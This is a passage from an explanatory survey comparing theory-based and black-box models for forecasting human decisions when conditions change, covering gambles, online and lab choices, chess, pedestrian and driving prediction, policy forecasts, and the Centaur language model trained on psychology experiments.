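| Random forest | 2.71 to 31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | 2.75 to 33.62 | 1.02 to 5.33 | 1.01 to 5.29 |

The upper limits of the black boxes' errors in dollars were about twice those of the theories. The last column makes the forest look slightly worse than it is, because a refitted forest gets a low error partly by memorising noise in the answers it is scored on. The dollar column doesn't have this problem.

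Expected utility had the largest error within pools, but it had the narrowest interval for error relative to the best fit and lost little accuracy when applied to other pools. Liang, a co-author of the study, argues that such a model can be more valuable than one that is highly accurate in a single setting.

The intervals overlap, and their lower limits are almost the same. The random forest had a smaller error than prospect theory in about 35% of the pairings, and in many others the two were close. But the forest's error was sometimes far larger, up to 32.8 times that of prospect theory, while prospect theory rarely did much worse than the forest. The main reason to prefer prospect theory here is to avoid the occasional very large error.

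The forecast intervals assume that the new pool is like a random draw from the same population as the old ones. Andrews and colleagues relaxed this assumption by allowing some kinds of pool to be more common among future targets than in their data. However far they relaxed it, prospect theory's worst-case limit stayed below the forest's at every percentile from the median upwards. In a stricter comparison, they applied the same change to both models, choosing the change that most favoured the forest. For errors in dollars, prospect theory then kept its advantage only from about the 95th percentile upwards.

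One study supplied 30 of the pools, so they also repeated the analysis treating each of the 14 papers as a single group, and the black boxes still transferred worse.

### New people or new gambles

The obvious explanation is overfitting. Andrews and colleagues give the example of superstitions about numbers. One study found that, in neighbourhoods with an above-average share of Chinese residents, houses with numbers ending in 4 sold for 2.2% less and those ending in 8 for 2.5% more. If people in one pool felt similarly about the digits in prizes, a random forest could learn this pattern and wrongly apply it to people who didn't share those feelings. The theories could not make this mistake because they have no parameter for particular digits.

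The 30-country study could be used to test this explanation, because participants in 29 countries valued the same 28 gambles and those in the other country valued 24 of them. A forest that had overfitted to one group's peculiarities should have predicted the other countries badly. The forecast intervals for the errors in dollars were indistinguishable across the models. Relative to the best fit, the upper limits were all around 1.25 or lower, whereas the forest's had been 6.42 in the full data.

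The researchers then changed the gambles and kept the people the same. They took the 24 gambles that participants in all 30 countries had valued, pooled the answers across countries, fitted each model to one gamble and predicted the answers to another. The theories' advantage was even larger than in the full data. Model shift alone produced almost no gap, so the advantage came mainly from covariate shift.

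To illustrate the difference, the study supposes that one group values an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. An expected-utility model and a decision tree fitted to that answer both predict that a second group will also value the gamble at $3. If the second group values it at $4, both models have a squared error of 1. Now suppose a group values a new gamble, which pays $20 with a probability of 1 in 10 and $10 otherwise, at $11. The expected-utility model, using the risk aversion estimated from the first answer, predicts just under $11. The tree was fitted to only one answer, so it predicts $3 again, even though the new gamble always pays at least $10, and its squared error is 64.

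Training on a single gamble is an extreme test, because a forest can then only return an average of the answers to it. The theories also did better after training on three or five gambles, although the intervals narrowed for every model. A more restrictive theory was safer when the training data covered few situations. Among the versions of prospect theory, one with a single free parameter, $\gamma$, had the lowest upper limit for errors in dollars, and the full version, with four parameters, had the highest.

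Flexibility alone still cannot explain the main result. The work on restrictiveness found that the four-parameter version of prospect theory can also imitate most patterns of answers to two-prize gambles. Yet this version transferred much better than the black boxes.

### What the training gambles left out

If changes in the gambles cause the gap, a forecaster should be able to predict it without seeing anyone's answers. For each pair of pools, Andrews and colleagues divided the forest's transfer error by prospect theory's. They then tried to predict this ratio from properties of the gambles, such as the average prize and how much the prizes varied.

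| Information used to predict the ratio | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None, predicting the same ratio every time | 2.57 |
| Gambles in the new pool | 2.52 |
| Gambles in the training pool | 0.98 |
| Gambles in both pools | 0.76 |

The gambles in the training pool were by far the most informative about how the forest's error would compare with prospect theory's, and the most useful single feature was whether the larger prize varied. In three pools it did not, so participants in each had seen the same pair of prizes with different probabilities. When the forest was trained on one of these pools, its predicted error was 5.47 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.43 times in all other cases. A forest trained on a single pair of prizes cannot learn how much more people value larger ones, whereas both theories assume that more money is better.

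These three training pools account for 129 of the 1,892 pairings, or 6.8%. Since the upper limits in the main table exclude only the largest 5% of errors, a few unusually narrow experiments may be responsible for much of the black boxes' poor results. In the remaining pairings, the black boxes are still at a disadvantage, but a far smaller one, with a ratio of 1.43. Before using a black box in a new setting, a forecaster can therefore check whether the training data vary in the respects that will change.

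The forest's forecast interval was considerably narrower after training on three pools instead of one, though both black boxes still had higher upper limits than the theories. Andrews and colleagues also changed how they tuned the black boxes, so some of the improvement may have come from better tuning. With one training pool, they used the software's default settings because tuning on that pool alone made transfer worse. With three, they chose the settings that worked best when predicting one training pool from the others.

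The study tested only two off-the-shelf learners, neither of them a neural network, on one task. Kernel regression was a particularly weak choice for extrapolation because its prediction falls towards zero as a gamble becomes less like any in the training data. Zero is a poor guess for a gamble with unusually large prizes, and a modeller who expected such gambles would probably choose another method. Wu uses the same pools and calls the evidence that black boxes lose their advantage elsewhere "suggestive". Both versions leave the transfer performance of hybrid models to future work.

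### When online and laboratory choices disagree

A black box can also transfer badly after training on thousands of varied problems. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues examined networks trained on Choices13k, whose participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. They compared Choices13k with data from the 2015 prediction contest, in which 446 people at two Israeli universities made choices about 150 problems in a laboratory.

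A network that had learned from Choices13k how people in general choose between gambles should also have predicted the laboratory choices well. The researchers trained several models on each dataset and tested them on held-out problems from both. The table gives the squared errors multiplied by 100. The forests also received inputs based on psychological theory.

| Model | Trained on | Error, laboratory | Error, online |
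|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | Laboratory | 0.98 | 2.53 |
| Random forest | Laboratory | 1.10 | 1.76 |
| Network pretrained on BEAST | Laboratory | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| Random forest | Online | 1.44 | 1.03 |
| Network pretrained on BEAST | Online | 1.38 | 1.00 |
| Same network without pretraining | Online | 1.94 | 1.30 |

Every model predicted choices better in the setting its training data came from. The networks trained on online data did well on new online problems, so they had not simply memorised their training data. On the laboratory problems, however, their error was more than twice that of a network trained on far fewer human choices made in a laboratory.

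BEAST, the psychological theory, predicted the online choices almost as badly as the neural network trained on laboratory data. A theory can therefore also fail to transfer when people respond differently to the same kind of problem.

Pretraining on synthetic choices from BEAST reduced the online network's error on laboratory problems from 1.94 to 1.38. Those choices were meant to imitate laboratory ones, so the pretrained network already had some information about the test setting. The improvement therefore may not show that a theoretical prior helps with transfer.

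### Correcting for extra noise

Because the two datasets have few problems in common, Thomas and colleagues compared the networks' predictions rather than the two groups' answers. They gave the laboratory network and the online network the problems from Choices13k and looked for features that predicted where the networks disagreed. Features from psychology explained the disagreements better than the prizes and probabilities alone. The three that predicted disagreement consistently all measured how far one gamble could be expected to pay more than the other. Where one gamble was clearly better, the online network predicted a more even split between the two gambles than the laboratory network did.

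Extra randomness would produce this pattern, and earlier research had already found more variable behaviour on Mechanical Turk than in laboratories. The researchers therefore built a model in which some online participants guess and the rest choose as the laboratory network predicts, with some added noise. For example, if 20% of participants guess and 95% of the others choose the better gamble, the share of the whole group choosing it is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.86. If the others are split evenly, the share stays at 0.5 however many participants guess.

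Adding this noise to the laboratory network reduced its error on the online test problems from 2.77 to 1.53, without retraining the network. That was better than any other model not trained on Choices13k, but worse than the models trained on it. Thomas and colleagues estimate that the noise accounts for more than half of the discrepancy between the datasets. TU Darmstadt's press release, *Dataset bias in machine learned theories of economic decisions* (2024), reports that the model explains the differences, without mentioning that the explanation is partial.

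Some of the remaining discrepancy may come from the laboratory network, which was trained on few real problems and had to extrapolate to thousands of others, relying heavily on what it had learned from BEAST. When its predictions differ from the online network's, the two groups of people may choose differently, or the laboratory network may predict its own group's choices incorrectly. Researchers would have to give both groups the same problems to separate these explanations.

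### Whether to blame the model or the data

The networks trained on online data predicted the online participants' choices accurately, but what they learned is not a theory of how people in general make decisions. Rothkopf, one of the researchers, makes a similar point in TU Darmstadt's press release, saying that a network's success on one dataset doesn't guarantee success on other gambles or on everyday decisions. The laboratory data have the same limitation. Volunteers in a university laboratory may pay more attention than online workers, but someone choosing a phone contract at the end of a long day may behave more like the online workers.

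Noise of this kind is a form of model shift, because it changes how people respond to the same gamble. In the 30-country test, theories had almost no advantage over black boxes under model shift, and BEAST's poor result on the online choices fits this. The most useful assumption for the online data concerned how the two groups differed. It could be added to a neural network as easily as to a theory and left only a few numbers to estimate. A forecaster using the Boltzmann rule could make a similar correction by lowering β.

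The correction requires some knowledge of the new group, such as a small sample of its choices. Applying it to the wrong people makes the predictions worse. For example, the extra noise raised the laboratory network's error on laboratory problems from 0.53 to 1.43.

### Hybrids and newer transfer tests

A hybrid could in principle combine a theory's ability to extrapolate with a network's accuracy on familiar problems. BEAST-GB's success in new experimental contexts is evidence for this. More recent evidence comes from the pricing of financial options, which give their holders the right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. In *Teaching Economics to the Machines*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a network on synthetic data from an economic model of option prices and then on real data, much as Bourgin and colleagues had done with BEAST.

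The hybrid predicted prices substantially better than either the economic model or a purely data-driven one. The gains were especially large when data were scarce, when markets were unstable, and when the economic model was not too badly misspecified. The gains in unstable markets suggest that the prior helped when conditions changed. But an option's price reflects the behaviour of many traders, so this is only indirect evidence about predicting one person's decisions.

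In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) tested whether simple behavioural models transfer between kinds of decision. They fitted an interpretable model to choices from several economic decision problems, used it to predict choices in a problem they had left out, and compared it with a model trained directly on that problem. Across seven problems, the transferred models lost substantial accuracy, and the loss was systematic. The decision-makers were language models, which may be less consistent than people from one problem to another. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a model will transfer because it is simple and interpretable. The model also has to describe something about the decision-maker that stays the same when the problem changes.

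## Evidence from chess, traffic and public policy

Experimenters designed nearly all the choices described so far. Chess players, drivers and households leave records of decisions they made outside experiments, and some of those records cover events that no experimenter could arrange, such as the opening of a railway.

Chess allows an unusually direct test of the rationality assumption, because nearly everyone is trying to win and programs can find good moves far better than any person can. A forecaster can therefore compute what a rational player would do and compare it with what people did in millions of public games.

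### Strong programs and weaker players

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, measured how often chess programs picked the move that a person had played. They took the games from Lichess, a free site where the average rating is 1525 and a higher rating means a stronger player, and sorted them into nine rating bands from 1100 to 1900. They dropped the opening moves, which players may have memorised, and moves made with less than 30 seconds remaining. This left about 500,000 positions per band.

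"Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior" compares three kinds of chess program. Stockfish searches through possible continuations and scores the resulting positions. Leela also searches, but uses a neural network that learned by playing against itself. Maia has a similar network design to Leela's but was trained on 12 million human games for each rating band, and it predicts a move without looking ahead.

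| Program | Highest accuracy in any band | Band where it did best |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, search depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, search depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, search depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, strongest version | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

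Chess sites often weaken a program by limiting how far ahead it searches, which is a simple form of bounded rationality. Limiting Stockfish's search makes it easier to beat but doesn't make its play more human. Every version predicted strong players' moves better than weak players', and the strongest versions predicted best at almost every skill level, even for weak players.

Adding random errors through the Boltzmann rule would improve the log-likelihood but not these accuracy figures, because Stockfish's highest-scoring move would still be the most probable. People prefer particular inferior moves, and random noise around the best move cannot be used to predict which ones.

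Each version of Maia was most accurate for players at or slightly above the level it learned from. *Maia-2* (2024) reports that accuracy falls substantially outside that range. Players of different strengths respond differently to the same position, so applying a model to players of another level is a case of model shift. The original Maia models also predicted serious mistakes better than Leela did, although every program predicted bad moves less accurately than good ones.

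When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had Maia also search ahead to calculate which move a player should make, its accuracy in predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

### Search that stays close to human habits

That conclusion turned out to depend on how the search used the network. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, took the same Maia networks and added a search with an adjustable penalty for departing from what people tend to play. If $\tau(a)$ is the probability that the human-trained network gives to move $a$, and $Q(a)$ is the value of that move according to the search, the idea is to choose probabilities $\pi$ that maximise

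$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

For fixed values, the solution is

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

This is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/λ, multiplied by how natural each move looks to people. If every move looked equally natural, it would reduce to the usual rule. (The tree search that they used for chess approximates a close relative of this formula, with the divergence taken in the other direction.)

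Suppose the network gives a natural-looking move a 70% probability and a better but less obvious one 30%, and the better move is worth 0.1 more. With λ = 0.5, the predicted probability of the better move rises only to 34%. With λ = 0.1 it rises to 54%, so the forecaster expects the player to find it. With λ = 0.01 the human network has almost no effect, and the prediction is close to 100%.

The table shows accuracy with no search, with the best penalty setting, and with the weakest penalty tested. The standard errors are about 0.1 percentage points or less.

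| Players | Network alone | Best penalty | Weakest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

Search probably hurt Maia in the earlier study because the link to human habits was too weak, which lowers accuracy in every row of the last column. For stronger players, the best penalty was weaker and the gain from search was larger. Both patterns fit the idea that stronger players plan further ahead, though Jacob and colleagues add that they may simply be more sensitive to small differences in value.

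Adding search improved accuracy slightly and playing strength greatly. Without search, the strongest Maia network played hundreds of rating points below the people it imitated. Under some settings, the version with search beat the one without it in more than 90% of games and still predicted people's moves better. The method also worked in Diplomacy, a board game in which players move simultaneously. Search combined with the human network predicted expert moves as well as imitation alone did, and played much better. Search without that network predicted expert moves badly.

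### Chess prediction in 2026

Later models have become more accurate mostly by learning better from recorded games. The figures below all use the same 884,049 positions from fast games played on Lichess in 2022.

| Model | Accuracy | Searches ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Original Maia, using the closest rating band | 51.6% | No |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | No |
| Allie | 55.7% | No |
| Allie with search | 55.9% | Yes |
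| Maia-3 | 57.1% | No |

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced Allie, a chess model that treats a game as a sequence of moves, as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. Allie learned from 91 million games to predict both the next move and how long a person would think about it, and it searches more in positions where people would take longer. The search added only 0.2 percentage points to its accuracy in predicting moves, but it helped Allie match its opponents' strength. In 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess, the average gap in strength was 49 rating points, at which the stronger side would expect to score about 57%.

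Maia-3 is the best of these models and has less than a quarter of Allie's parameters. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the improvement to a network that treats each square of the board as a unit and learns how the squares relate, such as which ones a rook could reach. Giving the network the previous seven positions also helped substantially. Maia-3 therefore has a strong inductive bias about the geometry of chess, but not about how people decide.

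Search most clearly improves predictions for the strongest players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026), a single-author preprint, uses Maia-3 to list the 16 moves a person is most likely to play and Stockfish to score each one. A small network then adjusts Maia-3's probabilities using those scores. For people rated above 3000 playing fast games, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%.

To find out how much of this came from the engine, Carlson trained two copies of the small network on the same data, one with Stockfish's scores and one without. The scores cut the average negative log-likelihood by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, by 5.1% for those rated 2900 to 3000 and by 9.6% for those above 3000. Replacing Stockfish with Leela gave similar results, except that the reduction above 3000 was 6.6%. Without engine scores, the extra training on elite games improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%.

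Some of the apparently human players may have been using engines. Accounts that Lichess labelled as bots or flagged for breaking its rules made up between 76% and 98% of the unfiltered data above a rating of 3000. Carlson removed them, but an engine would also be good at predicting any cheats Lichess had missed. Evidence from Go makes engine use less likely to be the whole explanation. Search improved predictions of professionals by 1.8% in games from 2014 and 2015, before they could study with superhuman programs, and by 2.2% in games from 2025. It made no difference for strong amateurs.

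Carlson also reports a 41% gain in positions where Maia-3's top-ranked move was a tactical mistake and the player avoided it. That figure is little help in judging forecasts, because nobody knows in advance whether the player will avoid the mistake. In positions where the human "deviated", the engine's scores made the prediction worse. The study had no engine scores for fast games by players rated below 2800, so it can't show whether this method would help with ordinary players.

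Jacob and colleagues tested ordinary players with a different method and found the same trend with skill. The assumption that people calculate well is most useful for predicting those who do, and it is also useful as a correction to a model of human habits. By itself, it never came close to matching a network trained on human games at the ratings McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg studied.

Selective publication is a smaller problem here than in most fields. The games are public, several groups use the same test positions, and the first Maia paper reported a negative result, that search had failed. But researchers still choose which settings to present, and nobody else has published a replication of Carlson's result.

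### What a network found in four-in-a-row

None of these chess models describes how a person thinks. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), says that there is still no step-by-step theory of human planning in chess, but describes one for a simpler game. In that game, two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins.

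In this theory, the player scores a position by adding up features such as three connected pieces. She then looks ahead, always extending the line of play that seems best so far, and drops lines that look poor. Random noise in the scores and occasional failures to notice a feature produce mistakes. This structured model has bounded rationality built in, and researchers had already tested and refined it extensively.

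Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, compared it with neural networks on the 82.8 million moves that Oh and Gobet mention, which came from 1.2 million users of a mobile app. They made the networks larger until extra size stopped helping, and treated the largest network's performance as an estimate of the noise ceiling.

| | Planning model | Largest network |
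|---|---|---|
| Moves predicted correctly | 34.88% | 41.71% |
| Log-likelihood per move | −2.17 | −1.87 |
| Typical probability given to the move played | 11% | 15% |

The planning model predicted the wrong move in 2.7 million test positions, most of which occurred only once. Kuperwajs and colleagues therefore used scientific regret minimisation, sorting positions by how much the model's prediction differed from the network's. They examined the positions with the largest differences and tried three fixes.

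People often opened in a corner, especially the upper left, although there is no strategic reason to do so. The first change added this preference to the model and improved its predictions slightly. The second change corrected a mistake that people didn't make. When the opponent threatened to win on the next move, the model often attacked elsewhere, because it had discarded the defensive move before examining it properly. Adding a weight for immediate threats gave the largest improvement. A third change, which let players value lines that had no room left to reach four, did not improve on the second.

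The theory overestimated how rationally people handle openings and underestimated how rationally they handle threats. The error about threats was larger, and a researcher who assumed that every error came from overestimating rationality would have misdiagnosed it.

The repairs closed only about a tenth of the gap in log-likelihood. Part of the remaining gap may come from fitting one set of parameters to more than a million people, since earlier work had found that individuals weigh the features differently. Every user also played against a program based on the same planning model, so the network's lead might differ in games between people.

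### Pedestrians and drivers

Someone crossing a room also has a goal, but the forecaster has to infer it. Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009), in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to recorded paths to estimate what people try to avoid, such as walking close to furniture. To predict a new path, the model infers the likely destinations from the person's steps so far and applies the Boltzmann rule to the routes to them.

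If somebody moves a table, the modeller changes the map and recomputes the routes with the same costs, and the predicted routes go around the table. A model that had learned only where people usually walk would predict that they walk straight through it. The paper claims this advantage for its method, and the planner in Swamy and colleagues' simulated driving study had a similar advantage over a black box. But the method would predict a detour whatever people did, so only recordings made after the table had moved could show whether they take it.

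In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2020) assumed that each pedestrian keeps walking in the same direction at the same speed. This rule ignores the pedestrian's goals, the map and other pedestrians. On the standard recordings, where the task is to forecast about five seconds of movement, it could still outperform the best neural networks of the time.

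Networks were usually trained on some places and tested on another. Schöller and colleagues found that the networks had learned the layout of the training places, such as where people tended to turn, and that this made their predictions worse elsewhere. Andrews and colleagues' black-box models had a similar problem when the gambles changed. In both comparisons, the safer model was the one less able to learn details specific to its training data. In Schöller and colleagues' comparison, that model did not assume rationality.

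The finding also casts doubt on earlier published results. For several years, researchers had reported progress by comparing one network with another, when a comparison with a baseline that takes one line to write could have shown how little of that progress was real. The finding does not carry over to busy junctions, where drivers brake, turn and give way, so a straight-line prediction soon becomes inaccurate.

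Predictors for self-driving cars now learn from far more data. MotionLM, which the self-driving company Waymo presented in 2023, divides movement into small steps and predicts them one after another for several road users at once, much as a language model predicts words. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Waymo researchers trained similar models on 500,000 hours of driving. As they used more computing power, error fell predictably, and the models also did better in simulations where their predictions affected what happened next.

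Some of these systems still use goals. They first predict where a car will be in a few seconds and then fill in the path. But they learn both steps from recordings and don't assume that the driver rationally picks the best route to the endpoint.

Large datasets have not made learned traffic models robust to every change of scene. In *CausalAgents* (2022), Roelofs and colleagues had people label which road users could affect a self-driving car's behaviour, then deleted the others from the recordings. The deletions changed the error of the models tested by 25% to 38%, although removing, say, a parked car on a side street should make no difference to the forecast. A planner that uses a few well-chosen features would ignore the parked car, but also anything relevant that the modeller had left out. These tests predate the largest models, and companies publish little about how their current systems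 fail.

### Forecasting a policy that nobody has tried

Governments often want to predict how people will behave under rules they have not experienced. Lucas (1976) argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that relationships fitted to past behaviour are unreliable for this purpose, because people change their behaviour in response to the policy.

His argument is easiest to see with inflation and unemployment. Suppose firms hire more when prices rise faster than they expected, so that

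$$u = 5 - 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^e)$$

where $u$ is unemployment, $\pi$ is inflation and $\pi^e$ is the inflation that firms expect, all in per cent. For years inflation varies around 2%, and firms expect 2%. An analyst who records only inflation and unemployment will find that each extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment, and will predict that 6% inflation would cut unemployment to 3%. If the government then holds inflation at 6%, firms come to expect 6%, and unemployment goes back to 5%.

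The fitted relationship was accurate while the old policy lasted, and more data from those years would not have revealed the problem. The change looks like model shift to the analyst, but recording people's expectations as well would show it to be covariate shift, as recording the raincoat did in the example of the woman with the umbrella.

Lucas concluded that economists should model the goals and constraints that stay the same when policy changes. Economists call a model built on people's goals and constraints a structural model. Lucas's critique shows how a black-box model can fail, but it doesn't show that any particular structural model has correctly identified which goals and constraints stay the same. Showing that requires comparing the model's forecast with the outcome.

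McFadden and his colleagues surveyed San Francisco Bay Area commuters before the BART rail system opened in the 1970s. They estimated how much time and money mattered in choosing between cars and buses, then used those weights in the Boltzmann rule, which economists call the logit model, to predict how many people would take the train. McFadden's Nobel lecture, *Economic Choices* (2001), reports that the model predicted BART would carry 6.3% of commuters, compared with an official forecast of 15%, and that the true figure was 6.2%.

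A model that had only learned who takes the bus could not have made this prediction unless it could describe a train using variables already in its data. Describing each form of transport by its times and costs made this possible. We learn less about black-box models from the comparison with the official forecast, because that forecast came from an older method that used totals for whole areas. McFadden said his team had been lucky to get so close, given the margin of error.

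In *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, Todd and Wolpin (2006) checked a model of parents' decisions about schooling and having children against a randomised experiment. The Mexican government paid poor families in some villages to keep their children in school and at first left other villages out. Todd and Wolpin fitted the model without using data from families receiving the subsidy.

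Those families had never received a subsidy for sending a child to school, but they had always lost the wages the child could have earned. Those wages varied, so the researchers could see how parents responded to different costs of schooling. They then treated the subsidy as a reduction in that cost. If a child could earn 100 pesos and the subsidy was 40, school would cost the family 60. The predicted effects were similar to those in the experiment.

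The researchers then used the model to compare payment schedules that nobody had tried, and found one that should raise schooling by more at a similar cost. That forecast depends on parents treating a peso of subsidy like a peso of lost wages. Parents who saw the payment as a sign that school was important might respond more strongly. The model may also be less accurate for a new schedule than for the one it was checked against.

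A government choosing between forecasts mainly wants the one that leads to the better programme. Gechter, Samii and colleagues (2018) developed a way to score forecasts on that basis in *Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference*. Each method, whether a structural model, an extrapolation from experiments elsewhere or an expert's opinion, recommends who should receive a payment. The results of a later experiment then show how well each set of recommendations would have worked. They applied this to cash transfers that depend on school attendance, using experiments in other countries and data collected in the target country before its programme began. Two methods that would pay the same families get the same score even if they predict different effects, so a structural model's theory can improve its score only by changing who is paid.

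The BART and Mexican forecasts are well known partly because they were right, and neither shows how often such forecasts fail. Todd and Wolpin kept the treated families' data out of the fitting, but the experiment's results were already available, so readers have to trust that the results did not influence the choice of model. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2005) covers rail forecasts whether or not they succeeded. Nine out of ten predicted too many passengers, and the average overestimate was 106%. Those forecasts came from many methods, and some forecasters had reasons to be optimistic, so the figure isn't a failure rate for McFadden's approach. Still, it is a better guide than the BART forecast to how far a planner should trust the next rail forecast.

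## Language models trained on human behaviour

Most of the predictors described so far handle a single kind of task. A network trained on choices between gambles, for example, cannot predict a chess move. A language model can take in any task that can be described in words. It also starts with a lot of information about people, because it has learned to predict text that people wrote. Psychologists have therefore begun training language models on records of experiments, hoping for one predictor that works across many experiments.

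### One model for 160 experiments

The most debated of these predictors is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They first assembled Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. They wrote out each participant's session as text, including the instructions, what the participant saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. The experiments cover gambles, memory, learning to sort objects, and many "bandit" tasks, in which people repeatedly choose between options with unknown payoffs and learn from the results.

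Binz and colleagues then took Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They left those parameters unchanged and added new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. They trained the new parameters to predict the participants' responses and ignored errors on the rest of the text. The training used no theory of decision-making, so Centaur is a black-box model, and its inductive bias comes largely from Llama's earlier training on text.

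The scores below are negative log-likelihoods per response, measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm), so lower is better. If one model scores $x$ nats lower than another, it gave the actual responses $e^x$ times as much probability on average (the geometric mean). Random guessing between two options scores ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised model |
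|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Bandit task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The specialised models were existing psychological theories, including prospect theory and several models of learning from rewards. Centaur beat them in all but one of the familiar experiments. Its average lead was about 0.13 nats, so it gave people's actual choices about 14% more probability.

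The other three rows test Centaur on tasks outside Psych-101. One is a familiar task in which people choose between spaceships that travel in search of treasure, with the spaceships replaced by magic carpets. Another is a bandit task with three options, whereas the bandit tasks in Psych-101 have either two options or more than three. The third tests logical reasoning, on which Psych-101 has no experiments.

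Some of the specialised models were weak baselines. The one in the third row was only slightly better than guessing among three options, which scores 1.10 nats. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, add that researchers usually fit such models to a participant's early choices and test them on that participant's later ones. Here the models had to predict people they had not been fitted to. Centaur could adjust to each new person by reading their earlier choices. Since people differ a great deal, this may explain part of its lead.

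### Does the model use the task?

Reading earlier choices can also make a model accurate for the wrong reason. Suppose a participant repeats the previous choice 80% of the time. A rule that always assigns an 80% probability to a repeat has an average log loss of 0.50 nats, much better than guessing, without using any information about the task.

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. They found that Centaur outperformed specialised models even when its input contained no description of the task. In other tasks, it did worse than those models when the earlier choices were missing.

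Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran a similar test on the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. They removed the instructions, replaced them with a misleading instruction to answer J every time, or deleted everything except the participant's choices. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks after either of the first two changes, and on two tasks when it had only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions.

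The test with the misleading instruction is weak evidence about prediction. Centaur was meant to predict what a participant did, and the transcripts showed participants pressing other keys, so a good forecaster would also have ignored the instruction. Removing the real instructions still left many clues about the task. In a task about planting trees, for example, the remaining text described each tree and how many points the participant would have earned by planting it. Centaur's predictions got worse in every altered condition, so it had been using at least some of the deleted text.

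Oh and Gobet tested the shortcut claim more broadly. They trained smaller language models on Psych-101 in much the same way as Centaur, then removed information step by step in 27 experiments. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

$$R = \frac{\ln k - L_{\text{after}}}{\ln k - L_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of response options and $L$ is the negative log-likelihood per response. A score of 1 means the model assigned probability 1 to every observed response, and 0 means it did no better than guessing.

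| What the model could read | Average R over eight models |
|---|---|
| The full transcript | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Placeholders such as "a shape" or "some points" for what people saw and earned | −0.12 |
| Past choices and a minimal list of options | −0.26 |

Replacing the stimuli and feedback with placeholders caused 75.7% of the total loss over the three steps. This is strong evidence against a pure shortcut, because a model that used only past choices, or only the layout of the transcript, would have kept its accuracy. Past choices were enough in the two sequential tasks Xie and Zhu examined, but not on average across the 27 experiments.

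The order of earlier trials also affected the trained models' predictions roughly as it should. Shuffling those trials hardly changed the predictions when people picked the odd one out of three objects, a task in which each trial is independent of the last, but it did change them in a task where each offer depended on the previous answer. Oh and Gobet tested only one task of each kind.

However, transcripts full of placeholders are unlike anything the models saw in training. A model that only lacked information could score 0 by guessing. These models scored below 0, so the strange text probably caused some of the drop in performance.

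Training a separate model on the reduced transcripts avoids this problem. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (Xie, 2026) did this with simulated people whose decision rule was known. They chose repeatedly among four options with drifting payoffs. In one condition, they followed only what they had learned from their rewards, apart from occasional random choices. Llama scored 0.392 nats when trained on both choices and rewards, and 0.475 when trained on choices alone. Guessing scores 1.386, so the model trained on choices alone kept about 92% of the improvement over guessing. This is possible because someone who keeps returning to an option has usually been earning well from it.

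Xie then took the version trained with rewards and replaced each person's rewards with somebody else's. This worsened its score by 0.194 nats, while the same swap worsened the score of the rule that had generated the choices by 2.067 nats. The language model predicted choices well but responded far too weakly to the rewards behind them. These experiments therefore can't show how much people rely on rewards, because a predictor may use their past choices as a substitute. A forecaster using such a model to estimate how people would react to different payoffs could seriously underestimate the effect.

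### Familiar experiments and new ones

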